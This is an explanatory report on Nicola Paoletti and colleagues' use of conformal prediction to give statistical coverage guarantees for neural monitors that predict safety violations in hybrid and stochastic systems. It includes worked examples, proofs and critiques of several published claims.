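# Nicola Paoletti's use of conformal prediction to give statistical guarantees for neural predictors of system behaviour

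## Predicting safety violations, and how conformal prediction bounds the error

Predictive monitoring means predicting at runtime, from a system's current state, whether the system will violate a requirement within a fixed time. A controller warned early enough can switch to a fail-safe mode. Nicola Paoletti, a Senior Lecturer in Computer Science at King's College London, has published on the problem since 2018, at first with Scott Smolka and Scott Stoller of Stony Brook University and later mostly with Francesca Cairoli and Luca Bortolussi of the University of Trieste. His King's profile page, *Nicola Paoletti*, lists cyber-physical systems, formal verification and AI safety among his interests. All of the work is joint, and Cairoli is the first author of much of it.

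### From model checking to a neural network

Most of the systems in this work are hybrid systems, whose state combines continuous quantities with discrete modes, such as a heater's temperature and its on/off switch. The classical way to verify one is model checking, in which software analyses a mathematical model of the system to decide whether any trajectory from a given state breaks the requirement. *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (Phan, Paoletti and colleagues, 2018) explains that this question is undecidable for all but a few restrictive classes of hybrid system, even over a limited time horizon, so the tools approximate. Some tools compute a region that contains every state the system could reach, and possibly others, and return "unknown" when that region includes an unsafe state. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*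 (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023), a tutorial on the group's methods, treats "unknown" results as unsafe.

Model checking can be too slow for a monitor, which has to run repeatedly while the system operates, often on modest hardware. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2021), in *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches*, used the solver dReal as their model checker for two systems whose current state does not fully determine their next step. On a 24-core computer, dReal took an average of about 0.9 seconds to label each state of a cruise controller and 2.4 seconds for each state of a set of three water tanks. Their neural monitor needed about 2 milliseconds. Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi (2022), in *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes*, point out that systems that evolve at random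 require further computation, because the usual statistical approach has to simulate many possible futures from the current state.

The group does the heavy computation beforehand. They draw a sample of states, label each one with a model checker (or with a simulator, if the system is deterministic), and train a neural network to reproduce the labels. Only the network is used at runtime. On six nonlinear hybrid systems, Phan and colleagues reached accuracies between 99.25% and 99.98%, at roughly a millisecond per prediction. In a November talk at Oxford, *Conformal prediction for reliable AI*, Paoletti (2025) described this as trading "hard" model-checking guarantees for probabilistic ones. Even the hard guarantees depend on the accuracy of the system model, and the network inherits this limitation through its labels. A statistical bound on the network's errors limits how often it disagrees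 with the model checker, but does not cover errors in the model's physics.

In his talk, Paoletti gave the example of a classifier that labels MRI scans as normal or cancerous and is right on 90% of test images. That accuracy figure does not tell a doctor which outcomes remain plausible for a particular scan. The network's own class likelihoods are not a reliable guide either, because neural networks are often overconfident, even when they are wrong. Conformal prediction instead gives a set or interval that contains the true value with a probability the user chooses. This probability is an average over cases (marginal coverage), so it only partly answers the doctor's question about a single scan. Choosing a lower error rate makes the set larger.

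### Turning a requirement into a number

A monitor needs a precise requirement, which the group writes in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a formal language for statements about signals over time. The simplest STL statements are inequalities on the current state. These can be joined with "not", "and" and temporal operators such as "always" and "eventually", which apply over a stated time window.

The tutorial's running example is a point that moves across a plane and must avoid obstacles. A simpler version, with numbers made up for this report, has a vehicle that must stay clear of one round obstacle, centred at the origin with a radius of 2 metres, for the next two seconds. In STL, the requirement is "always, from 0 to 2 seconds, the distance to the centre exceeds 2 metres".

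Robustness is a number whose sign says whether a trajectory satisfies the requirement and whose size says by what margin. The rules for computing it follow the structure of the formula:

- for an inequality, it is the amount by which the inequality holds, here the distance minus 2;
- "not" flips the sign;
- "and" takes the smaller of two values;
- "always" takes the minimum over the time window, and "eventually" the maximum.

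Here are three possible paths from the same starting point, checked once a second, with all lengths in metres.

| Path | Positions at 0, 1 and 2 s | Distance to centre | Distance minus radius | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near pass | (−4, 3), (0, 3), (4, 3) | 5, 3, 5 | 3, 1, 3 | 1 |
| Collision | (−4, 3), (0, 1), (4, 3) | 5, 1, 5 | 3, −1, 3 | −1 |
| Wide pass | (−4, 3), (0, 6), (4, 3) | 5, 6, 5 | 3, 4, 3 | 3 |

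A single moment inside the obstacle makes the collision path's robustness negative, however much room the vehicle has before and after. The near pass satisfies the requirement, and would still satisfy it if gusts shifted each of its positions by less than a metre. Adding a second obstacle of radius 1 centred at (0, 8) changes the requirement to "always clear of both" and lowers the wide pass's robustness from 3 to 1, because at one second the vehicle is only 2 metres from the new centre.

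A yes-or-no monitor would treat the near pass and the wide pass alike. With robustness, a controller can also judge how hard to intervene. If the vehicle's motion is random, all three paths may be possible futures of the same state, which then has a distribution of robustness values. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) defines the monitoring problem as producing, from any state, an interval that contains the robustness of the future trajectory with a chosen probability. The group's neural predictive monitoring (NPM) gives yes-or-no verdicts, and its later quantitative predictive monitoring (QPM) gives such intervals. Both use the same statistical method.

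### The split conformal algorithm

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed conformal prediction in the 1990s. The original version retrains the predictor for every candidate output of every new case, which is too slow for runtime monitoring. Paoletti's group uses the split (or inductive) version, which trains once. It needs an error level α, the permitted probability of missing the true value, and a nonconformity score S(x, y), which measures how badly a candidate output y disagrees with the prediction for input x. Common scores are the absolute error |f(x) − y| for a numerical output such as robustness, where f is the network, and 1 minus the likelihood that the network gives to class y when the output is a class.

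1. Divide the labelled examples into a training set and a calibration set of n examples, and train the network on the training set alone.
2. Compute the score of each calibration example with its true output. This gives n numbers s₁, …, sₙ.
3. Let k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, that is, (n+1)(1−α) rounded up to a whole number. Take q to be the k-th smallest of the n scores. If k is larger than n, set q to infinity.
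4. For a new input x, return every output y with S(x, y) ≤ q.

With the absolute error as the score, the region is the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q, so step 4 needs no search over candidates. Steps 1 to 3 happen before deployment, so each prediction at runtime takes one pass through the network, one addition and one subtraction.

The "+1" in step 3 accounts for the new case, whose score belongs in the ranking but is not yet known. In the Oxford talk, Paoletti accounted for it by adding a score of infinity, the worst possible value, to the list. The (1−α)-quantile of this longer list is the same q.

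### Why the region covers the true value

The proof is short and shows what the guarantee depends on. Here sₙ₊₁ is the score of the new case with its true output.

The network was fixed before the calibration set was used, so the same rule assigns a score to each of the n+1 examples. Suppose that these examples are exchangeable, meaning that all (n+1)! orders in which they could have occurred are equally likely. Then all orderings of their scores are equally likely too. Assume for now that no two scores are equal. The new case's score, sₙ₊₁, has any given rank r in n! of the orderings, so the probability of that rank is n!/(n+1)! = 1/(n+1), whatever r is.

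The region contains the true output exactly when sₙ₊₁ ≤ q. That happens when at most k−1 calibration scores lie below sₙ₊₁, in other words when its rank is k or lower. There are k such ranks, each with probability 1/(n+1), so

P(the region contains the true output) = k/(n+1) ≥ 1−α,

where the inequality holds because step 3 rounded up. Equal scores do no harm: breaking ties at random makes the ranks uniform again, and ties can only add to the coverage. Without ties the rounding costs little, since coverage exceeds 1−α by less than 1/(n+1).

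The argument uses exchangeability only to show that every rank is equally likely. It requires no assumptions about the data distribution, the network's architecture or the quality of its predictions, and it holds for any finite n. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable even though each card changes the odds for the next. Successive states of one running system are generally not exchangeable. If the new case comes from harsher conditions than the calibration set, its score will tend to rank near the top, so the ranks are no longer equally likely.

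Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, express the same argument as a hypothesis test. A permutation test pairs the new input with a trial output y and checks whether the resulting n+1 examples look exchangeable. Its p-value is the fraction of the n+1 scores that are at least as large as the new example's score. The conformal region contains the outputs whose p-value exceeds α, so the method excludes an output only when its score would be too high relative to the calibration scores.

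Suppose the calibration set has n = 19 scores and α = 0.1. Then k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, so the interval extends above and below the prediction by the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.6 metres and the network predicts a robustness of 1 metre, the interval runs from 0.4 to 1.6 metres. The whole interval is above zero, so the monitor predicts that the vehicle will stay clear. Coverage is 18/20, or exactly 90%, if there are no ties.

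At α = 0.05 the rule picks the 19th score, the largest, and the interval becomes −0.1 to 2.1, so the monitor can no longer rule out a collision. At α = 0.04, k = ⌈19.2⌉ = 20, but there is no 20th calibration score. The threshold is therefore infinite and the interval is the whole number line, which always contains the answer but is useless for steering. In general, the interval is finite only if α is at least 1/(n+1), so a 1% error level takes at least 99 calibration examples and a 0.1% level at least 999. Those numbers are small for a designer who can generate labels by simulation, but large if each label requires a crash test.

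The coverage guarantee holds however inaccurate the network is. If a network predicts zero robustness for every state, each calibration score is the absolute value of the true robustness, and the interval runs from −q to q, with q large enough to cover 90% of cases. This interval is valid, but it always contains zero, so the controller can't use it to tell whether a state is safe. The group therefore reports two quantities for each monitor: validity, meaning how often the regions contain the true value, and efficiency, meaning how small they are. The algorithm guarantees validity, but efficiency depends on a good network, a sensible score and enough calibration data.

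### Bayesian networks and ensembles

Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles are alternatives to conformal prediction for estimating uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of single values, and the spread of the resulting predictions indicates uncertainty. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on different subsets of the data, or from different random starting weights, and the disagreement between their predictions indicates uncertainty.

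Paoletti objects to the Bayesian approach because its correctness depends on the prior, the distribution chosen for the weights before seeing data, and because its guarantees hold only in the limit of infinite data. Precise inference is also feasible only for small models, so practitioners use approximations. Ensembles have no correctness guarantee, and both approaches require a lot of computation.

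Bortolussi and colleagues built a conformal and a Bayesian version of the same monitor and tested how well each flagged the network's mistakes on six hybrid systems. Before any retraining, the conformal version caught 99.53% of the errors on average while rejecting about 5% of all predictions. The Bayesian version caught 95.27% and rejected 9.87% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples from the distribution of weights. With variational inference, an approximation that needs less computation, it caught 86.18% and rejected 5.19%.

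Tuning was also a burden. On the water tanks, enlarging the dataset without adjusting the Monte Carlo settings reduced the share of errors caught from 96.8% to 52.58%, and retuning raised it back to 96.45%.

These figures support using the conformal monitor in practice, but its advantage cannot be attributed to conformal prediction alone, because the two versions used different networks and different classifiers to decide which predictions to reject. Bortolussi and colleagues expected the Bayesian version to be more robust where sensor readings are noisy or incomplete. They did not test deep ensembles, and the argument against those is based on the computation they require and their lack of a guarantee.

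The two methods can also be combined. In the tutorial, Cairoli and colleagues apply conformal prediction to a Bayesian neural network, dividing each prediction error by the network's estimate of its uncertainty. This makes the intervals wider where the estimated uncertainty is high and narrower where it is low. The same coverage proof still applies because the division only changes the score.

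## Neural monitors that give verdicts and intervals

In their tutorial, Cairoli and colleagues sort the group's monitors along three dimensions: the system's dynamics, how much of its state the monitor can observe, and whether the output is a yes-or-no verdict or a robustness value. A deterministic system has one possible future from each state. A non-deterministic system has several, with no probabilities attached, and the futures of a stochastic system follow a probability distribution. The main monitors cover these combinations:

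| Monitor | Dynamics | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPM | Deterministic or non-deterministic | Full current state | Safe or unsafe |
| NPM under partial observability | Deterministic | Recent noisy measurements | Safe or unsafe |
| QPM | Stochastic | Full current state | Interval for robustness |

Cairoli and colleagues describe partial observability in non-deterministic systems as an open problem, because it is hard to work out which state such a system is in.

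### Verdicts, confidence and credibility

NPM grew out of the 2018 classifier by Phan and colleagues, which did not use conformal prediction. They could certify statistically that a classifier met a given overall accuracy. They also tuned their classifiers to miss fewer violations, which lowered the highest false-negative rate on their six systems from 0.0033 to 0.0015. But users could not tell which individual verdicts were doubtful. *Neural Predictive Monitoring* (2019), by Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, added conformal prediction to identify them, and the 2021 journal version describes the method in full.

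With two possible labels, each state gets two p-values, and the conformal region keeps the labels whose p-value exceeds α. Suppose a state has a p-value of 0.62 for "safe" and 0.03 for "unsafe":

- if α is below 0.03, the region contains both labels and gives no verdict;
- if α is at least 0.03 but below 0.62, it contains only "safe";
- if α is 0.62 or more, it is empty.

Confidence, here 0.97, is 1 minus the p-value of the label the network did not choose. Low confidence means that the other label is also plausible. Credibility, here 0.62, is the p-value of the chosen label. Low credibility means that even this label fits badly, which can happen when a state is unlike the calibration examples. A state with p-values of 0.02 and 0.01 has a confidence of 0.99 even though neither label fits it well, and the poor fit shows only in its credibility of 0.02.

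Bortolussi and colleagues overstate what confidence means when they informally describe it as the probability that the verdict is correct. In the example, 3% of the scores are at least as high as the score for "unsafe", but the share of similar states that are unsafe could be larger or smaller than 3%.

Setting thresholds for confidence and credibility by hand would be awkward, so the group trains a second, much simpler classifier, the rejection rule, to predict from a state's two values whether the network's verdict is wrong. The group trains it on the calibration set, where the true labels are known. Because the network's average accuracy is 99.68%, a calibration set of about 6,000 states contains only around 20 mistakes, so training gives each mistake extra weight.

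On test sets of 10,000 states, the rule caught every mistake in five of the six systems and 97.21% of them in the sixth, a helicopter controller. It also rejected many correct verdicts. For an inverted pendulum, the network made about 45 mistakes and the rule rejected about 537 verdicts, so roughly eleven of every twelve rejections were unnecessary. The designer must decide what the system does after a rejection, such as switching to its fail-safe mode or, if there is time, querying the model checker.

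Active learning reduces the number of rejections. The group drew 100,000 new states, kept those the rule rejected, labelled them with the model checker or simulator, and divided them between the training and calibration sets. After one round of retraining, rejection rates fell from 3.46–6.75% to 0.51–4.52%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen states brought little improvement.

Retraining in this way removes the monitor's formal guarantee. The coverage proof requires the calibration states to be exchangeable with the states met in use, and they no longer are once extra difficult states are added. Bortolussi and colleagues argue that conformal prediction remains sound because the new training and calibration states come from the same distribution, but the proof places no condition on the training set. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial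 Observability*, acknowledge that active learning forfeits the guarantee. In their experiments, coverage still rose from around 95% to between 96.6% and 99.99%, which they attribute to a more accurate network.

Even when the guarantee holds, coverage over all cases does not limit the error rate among accepted verdicts to α. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 states at α = 0.05 and accepts a verdict only when the region contains a single label. If 4,000 regions contain both labels, they always include the correct one, so all 500 misses that α permits could fall among the other 6,000 states, an error rate of 8.3%. The learned rejection rule does not guarantee such a limit either. Its detection rates were measured on test states from the same distribution as the calibration set.

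### Partial and noisy measurements

A real monitor often cannot observe the full state. In one of the 2021 test systems, a helicopter model with 28 variables, the monitor receives only noisy altitude readings. A single reading rarely identifies the state, so the monitor uses a short sequence of them.

Cairoli and colleagues compared two monitor designs. The end-to-end monitor uses one network to predict a verdict directly from measurements. The two-step monitor uses one network to reconstruct the recent states and another to classify them. The two networks are then trained together so that the classifier learns to handle reconstruction errors.

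The two-step design did somewhat better, rejecting 9% of verdicts on average against 11% for the end-to-end design. The gap was widest on the inverted pendulum, where the two-step design was 98.42% accurate and rejected 10.01% of verdicts, against 96.27% and 27.32% for the end-to-end design. On the water tanks the two were equally accurate, but the two-step monitor rejected more verdicts. Its general advantage is expected because it trains on the true states, which the end-to-end network never uses. Before active learning, both designs had coverage close to the 95% target.

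### Intervals for stochastic systems

One state of a stochastic system can lead to both safe and unsafe futures, so QPM predicts a range of robustness instead of a single label. Cairoli and colleagues build the monitor as follows, here with α = 0.1:

1. Draw a sample of states, simulate many random futures from each, and compute the robustness of every future.
2. Train a network to predict three quantiles of robustness from the state: the 5% quantile, which 5% of futures fall below, the median and the 95% quantile. Call the 5% and 95% predictions "lower" and "upper".
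3. For each simulated future in the calibration set, with robustness y, compute the score max(lower − y, y − upper).
4. Find the threshold q from these scores as in the split conformal algorithm. For a new state, return the interval from lower − q to upper + q.

At runtime, the last calculation takes microseconds on a graphics processor. The method, called conformalized quantile regression, can give wide intervals in states where the future is very uncertain and narrow ones elsewhere, whereas the absolute-error score gives every state an interval of the same width.

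The network learns quantiles through its training objective, the pinball loss. For the quantile at level a, a prediction p and an observed robustness y, the loss is

a · max(y − p, 0) + (1 − a) · max(p − y, 0).

At a = 0.05, the loss is 0.95 for each unit the prediction is too high and 0.05 for each unit it is too low. Raising the prediction slightly therefore adds 0.95 per unit to the loss for each future below the prediction and subtracts 0.05 per unit for each future above it. The two effects cancel when 5% of futures lie below the prediction, which makes it the 5% quantile.

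A trained network only approximates the quantiles, so step 3 scores its error. The score is the distance between the robustness and the nearer end of the predicted range, counted as positive if the robustness falls outside the range and negative if it falls inside. For example, if the network predicts a range of 0.5 to 2.0 metres for the vehicle avoiding an obstacle, a future with a robustness of 0.2 metres scores 0.3, because it lies 0.3 metres below the range. A future with a robustness of 1.6 metres scores −0.4, because it lies inside the range, 0.4 metres from the upper end.

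If the calibration scores give q = 0.3, the monitor widens every predicted range by 0.3 metres at both ends. A new state with a predicted range of 0.2 to 1.5 gets the interval −0.1 to 1.8. If the network's ranges had been too wide and q were −0.1, the interval would shrink to between 0.3 and 1.4.

QPM labels a state "safe" if the whole interval is above zero, "unsafe" if it is all below zero, and "risky" if it contains zero. In this example the correction with q = 0.3 changes the label from safe to risky.

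### How well the intervals performed

Cairoli and colleagues tested QPM on four kinds of stochastic system: automated delivery of an anaesthetic, a heated tank whose pumps and valve can fail, heating in a building with two, four or eight rooms, and a network of two, four or six genes that repress each other. They used 1,000 training states, 500 calibration states and 100 test states per dimension of the system. They simulated 50 futures from each training and calibration state, and 500 from each test state, which gave a good estimate of the true range of robustness. Generating the data took around 20 hours for the largest systems.

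They counted a verdict as uncertain if the monitor labelled a state risky when the simulations showed it to be clearly safe or unsafe. A wrong verdict was a definite label that the simulations contradicted, such as "safe" for a risky state. The rate of wrong verdicts was below 4% except for a few of the monitors for combined requirements, where it was between 4% and 4.63%. They nonetheless state that it was always below 4%.

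Uncertain verdicts were usually below 10% but reached nearly 30% in some cases, mainly where one end of the true range was so close to zero that a small error in the interval could change the label. In Room 1 of the eight-room building, for example, the conformal correction widened the average interval by less than 2%, but wrong verdicts fell from 3.88% to 1.25% and uncertain ones rose from 28.75% to 31.13%.

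The intervals were on average 34% wider than the range containing 90% of the simulated values. The excess varied from 0.3% to 170% and was largest for the anaesthesia system with the requirement that its variables stay within safe limits. That monitor also had the lowest coverage, 87.98% against a target of 90%. Its intervals were far too wide on average, so coverage this low means that some were badly placed or too narrow. The network had evidently learned the quantiles poorly. The conformal correction adjusts every interval by the same amount, so it cannot repair errors that differ from state to state, and here it raised coverage only from 87.86% to 87.98%.

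The theorem concerns average coverage over many possible calibration sets, so a shortfall of two points does not refute it. The calibration sets were also less informative than their size suggests, because the 50 futures from one state share a starting point and are not independent. Still, the result conflicts with the paper's conclusion that QPM always met its guarantees. Measured coverage for the individual rooms and genes was closer to the target, between 89.09% and 91.58%.

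### Combining monitors for two requirements

Each QPM monitor works for one requirement. A designer who has one monitor for the temperature in room 1 and another for room 2 might want to combine them into a monitor for "both rooms stay in range" without training a new network. The robustness of an "and" is the smaller of the two requirements' robustness values, and the robustness of an "or" is the larger. Cairoli and colleagues propose two ways to combine monitors for these connectives, but neither works for temporal operators such as "always".

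The simpler way is to take the union of the two finished intervals, which needs no new data. According to the paper, if each interval has coverage of at least 1−α, so does their union, for both "and" and "or".

This claim is false. Suppose that, for some state, both monitors return the interval from 0 to 2, and that the state has ten equally likely futures:

| Futures | Robustness, room 1 | Robustness, room 2 | Smaller value | In the union? |
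|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | −1 | 1 | −1 | No |
| 1 of 10 | 1 | −1 | −1 | No |
| 8 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Each interval contains its own room's robustness in nine futures out of ten, so each has 90% coverage. The union is again the interval from 0 to 2, but it contains the smaller value in only eight futures, so its coverage is 80%, or 1−2α. In the other two futures, the smaller value is a violation and lies below the interval, which is the dangerous kind of miss for a safety monitor.

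The error is in the first line of the proof in the paper's supplement, which expands the probability that the smaller value lies in the union using the formula for the probability that *at least one* of the two values does. These are different events. In the first row of the table, for example, room 2's value is in the union but the smaller value is not. A weaker bound does hold. The union has coverage of at least 1−2α, because the smaller value must lie in the union if both values lie in their own intervals, and the probability that either interval misses is at most 2α. A designer who wants 90% coverage can therefore get it by building each interval at the 95% level.

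In the experiments the union did much better than this worst case, with coverage between 89.88% and 94.29% across 20 pairs of rooms or genes, and above 91% for 17 of them. One likely reason is that the union starts at the lower of the two lower ends, which leaves extra room for at least one of the values. Another is that a typical interval has misses both above and below it, but a value above the union does no harm to an "and" if the other value is smaller and lies in the union. These results support using the union for systems like the ones tested, but they do not establish the general claim. The experiments did not include "or".

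The other way to combine monitors is to recalibrate. For the "and" of two requirements, the designer takes the smaller of the two predicted lower quantiles and the smaller of the two upper quantiles, and treats the pair as the prediction of a new network. The designer then computes the conformal correction from calibration futures scored on the combined requirement. A designer who has kept the simulated futures can score each one by taking the smaller of its two known robustness values. The ordinary coverage proof applies because it holds for any predictor.

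Recalibrated intervals had coverage between 89.02% and 90.64%. On average they were 10% wider than the range from the simulations, compared with 19% for the union and 12.5% for a network trained from scratch on the combined requirement. The narrower intervals did not always give better verdicts. For rooms 1 and 6 of the eight-room building, the recalibrated monitor was wrong on 4.63% of test states, nearly always by calling an unsafe state safe, while the network trained from scratch was wrong on 0.63%.

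## What the coverage probability averages over

In their original paper on QPM, Cairoli and colleagues sought intervals that cover the robustness with probability 1−α from each given state. Their method does not achieve this, because its guarantee averages over states. The journal version, *Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity* (Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues, 2025), restated the problem to match the method. It requires marginal coverage, which means that the interval must contain the robustness of a random future from a randomly drawn state with probability at least 1−α. It treats conditional coverage, which has to hold separately for each state or group of cases, as a further goal.

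Suppose a system is equally often in two states, A and B, and the monitor's intervals cover 100% of the futures from A and 80% of those from B. Average coverage is then the guaranteed 90%. If the interval at B lies entirely above zero, the monitor labels B safe. A correct "safe" label means that at least 95% of futures satisfy the requirement, because the lower end of the interval estimates the 5% quantile. But 20% of the futures from B fall outside the interval, and all of them could violate the requirement.

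### Coverage with a single calibration set

The guarantee also averages over calibration sets. A designer usually calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold q, and coverage with that q may be above or below the target. If the n calibration scores are independent and have no ties, coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as before. This is because replacing each score with the probability that a new score is at or below it gives n independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The coverage is the k-th smallest of these draws, which has this Beta distribution. Its mean is k/(n+1), as in the coverage proof, and its spread shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

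With 19 calibration scores and α = 0.1, about 8% of calibration sets give coverage below 80%. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues measured this effect on images of colon tissue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025). With a 90% target and 10 calibration images, 19% of calibration sets gave coverage below 85%, close to the 20% that the Beta formula predicts. The problem disappeared with 200 calibration images.

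QPM's calibration sets are much larger. Cairoli and colleagues calculate that coverage lies, with 99% confidence, between 0.896 and 0.903 for 50,000 scores and between 0.898 and 0.902 for 200,000 scores. These ranges assume that the scores are independent, but the scores from the 50 futures simulated from each calibration state are not. In a two-dimensional system, the 50,000 scores come from only 1,000 states.

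In the worst case, all 50 scores from a state are equal, so the calibration set is equivalent to only 1,000 independent scores. The Beta formula then gives a coverage range of about 0.874 to 0.923. This is this report's calculation, not the paper's. If coverage instead varies between states with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a similar calculation gives roughly 0.891 to 0.909.

Statisticians call such data hierarchical. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas point out in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) that exchangeability fails when observations come in groups with different distributions, such as repeated measurements on each patient. Lee, Barber and Willett cover the design that QPM uses, with several outputs for each input, in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023). Their correction gives each of the K calibration groups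 a weight of 1/(K+1), divided equally among the group's scores. The remaining 1/(K+1) goes to a score of infinity, which stands for the new case's group.

This restores the average guarantee with almost no change to the threshold. With 1,000 states and 50 futures from each, the threshold moves from the 45,001st smallest score to the 45,045th. In *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) express the correction as an increase of (1−α)/K in the quantile level, which is 0.09 percentage points here. So grouping the scores hardly affects QPM's average coverage. Its main effect is that coverage with a particular calibration set can be further from 90% than the published range suggests.

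### Missing every violation

A monitor can reach its coverage target and still miss every violation. If 10% of trajectories violate the requirement, intervals that cover all the satisfying trajectories and none of the violating ones have 90% coverage. Cairoli and colleagues address this with sign-conditional coverage, which requires 90% coverage among satisfying trajectories and, separately, among violating ones:

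1. Split the calibration futures by the sign of their robustness.
2. Compute a threshold q₊ from the satisfying futures and a threshold q₋ from the violating ones.
3. For a new state, widen the predicted range by q₊ at both ends and keep the part at or above zero. Then widen the original range by q₋ and keep the part below zero. Return both parts.

The usual ranking argument applies within each group if new trajectories of one sign are exchangeable with calibration trajectories of the same sign. Suppose the network predicts a range of 0.2 to 1.5 metres, with q₊ = 0.1 and q₋ = 0.6. The satisfying part runs from 0.1 to 1.6 and the violating part from −0.4 to 0, so the monitor labels the state risky. With a single threshold of 0.1, it would have labelled the state safe.

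Sign-conditional coverage limits how many violations the monitor misses. An interval labelled safe contains no negative values, so it fails to cover the outcome whenever a violation follows. At 90% coverage of violations, at most 10% of violating trajectories can start from states labelled safe. If 10% of all trajectories are violations and half of all trajectories start from states labelled safe, then at most 2% of the trajectories from those states are violations. With marginal coverage alone, the figure could be as high as 20%. Both figures are averages over all the states labelled safe, so the rate at a particular state could be higher.

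But violations are often rare, which leaves few examples for computing q₋. These examples may also lie far below the predicted range, which makes q₋ large. At α = 0.1, q₋ is infinite if there are fewer than nine violating calibration futures, and the monitor can then never label a state safe.

### Coverage at every state

No useful method can guarantee coverage at every state from finite data without assumptions about the distribution. If a method guarantees coverage of at least 1−α at every input, whatever the distribution, its intervals must have infinite expected length whenever the inputs are continuous. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, attribute this theorem to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014).

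The reason is that a new continuous state almost never coincides with a calibration state. Robustness could therefore behave quite differently in a tiny region around the new state without this showing in the data, and a guarantee for every distribution has to allow for that. Simulating many futures from the current state gets around the theorem by supplying data for that exact state, but QPM was designed to avoid this slow computation.

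Lee and colleagues partly solve this problem for data with several outputs per input by limiting the average squared miss rate to α², which penalises uneven coverage. In the example of A and B, the miss rates are 0 and 0.2, so the average square is 0.02, twice the limit of 0.01. QPM's calibration sets already contain the repeated futures that this method needs, but Cairoli and colleagues chose localized conformal prediction instead.

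*Conformal prediction with localization* (Guan, 2019) introduced localized conformal prediction, and *Localized Conformal Prediction* (Guan, 2021) developed it further. Ordinary conformal prediction weights all calibration scores equally. The localized version gives more weight to scores from inputs near the new one, for example with a weight that falls exponentially with distance, and sets the threshold from the weighted scores. If the network predicts well in open space and badly near obstacles, a single threshold of 0.3 metres might become 0.1 metres in open space and 0.8 metres near an obstacle.

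The new weights break the ranking argument, because the scores no longer count equally. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) that the method needs a recalibration step to regain its marginal guarantee. In the version that Cairoli and colleagues use, this step replaces α with a stricter error level, α̃:

1. Choose a candidate α̃ no larger than α.
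2. Centre the weights on each calibration point in turn and compute its local threshold at level α̃.
3. Check that enough calibration scores fall within their own local thresholds to give coverage of 1−α. The new case's score is unknown, so the check has to succeed with two different substitutes for it.
4. Use the largest α̃ that passes. If none does, return an infinite interval.

The monitor has to repeat this search for every new state while the system is running. In a direct implementation, the work grows with the square of n, the number of calibration scores, so 50,000 scores give 2.5 billion pairs. Cairoli and colleagues note that a more efficient implementation can reduce the work to the order of n log n.

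They call the result "quasi-conditional" coverage and write it as a probability of at least 1−α given the exact state, which, taken literally, is the guarantee the theorem rules out. Elsewhere in the paper they describe it as approximate and holding within a neighbourhood of the state, as Paoletti did in his Oxford talk. The recalibration step guarantees only marginal coverage, though coverage near a particular state should improve if nearby states have similar prediction errors. Hore and Barber, in *Conformal prediction with local weights* (2023), obtain formal local guarantees by adding randomness to the procedure.

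### Results on five systems

Cairoli and colleagues tested these methods on the four kinds of system from the earlier QPM study and on a new one, in which several agents move towards a goal while an adversary tries to keep them from it. The requirement is that no two agents come too close to each other. The monitor receives the agents' positions but not their velocities or the goal. For localization, the group gave equal weight to the ten nearest neighbours of the new state and none to the rest.

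For some of the monitors, the table gives the percentage of test states with a wrong verdict, followed by the percentage with an uncertain one.

| System | Ordinary QPM | Sign-conditional | Localized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | 3.5 / 0 | 0 / 6.5 | 0.5 / 1 |
| Heated tank | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Four-room building, room 2 | 3.75 / 0.25 | 0 / 27.25 | 3.25 / 0 |
| Eight-room building, room 1 | 0 / 31.75 | 0 / 31.75 | 12.75 / 25 |
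| Two genes, gene 2 | 2 / 1 | 2.5 / 1 | 1 / 1.5 |
| Two agents and an adversary | 4 / 27 | 0.5 / 60 | 5.5 / 26 |

Sign-conditional calibration removed most of the wrong verdicts, usually by labelling more states risky. On the heated tank, it increased the average interval width from 0.273 to 0.607 without changing the verdicts. For one gene in the four-gene network, one in the six-gene network and one room in the eight-room building, the intervals were infinitely wide and every verdict was uncertain. Ordinary QPM had labelled all of those states correctly.

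The group also monitored the agents' time robustness, which measures how far a trajectory can shift in time before it stops satisfying the requirement. Violations were so scarce that the sign-conditional intervals had an average width of 2.03, wider than the entire range of the values, which were scaled to between −1 and 1. Cairoli and colleagues acknowledge that such intervals may have no immediate practical use, but consider them a helpful sign that the data are unbalanced.

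Localization narrowed the intervals for the anaesthesia system from 0.320 to 0.241 while coverage rose from 89.79% to 90.88%. The group also checked coverage at each test state by plotting the share of its simulated futures that fell inside its interval. With localization, these shares clustered more closely around 90% and had far fewer outliers. Coverage still differed between satisfying and violating trajectories, so the group also combined the two methods.

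Localization sometimes made verdicts less safe despite better average results. In room 1 of the eight-room building, it left average coverage almost unchanged, at 90.47%, but the monitor wrongly labelled 12.75% of states safe, an error ordinary QPM never made there. A narrower interval can contain the required share of futures and still exclude the violations. Cairoli and colleagues state that wrong verdicts were below 5% in every configuration, but this result and several others in their tables contradict that.

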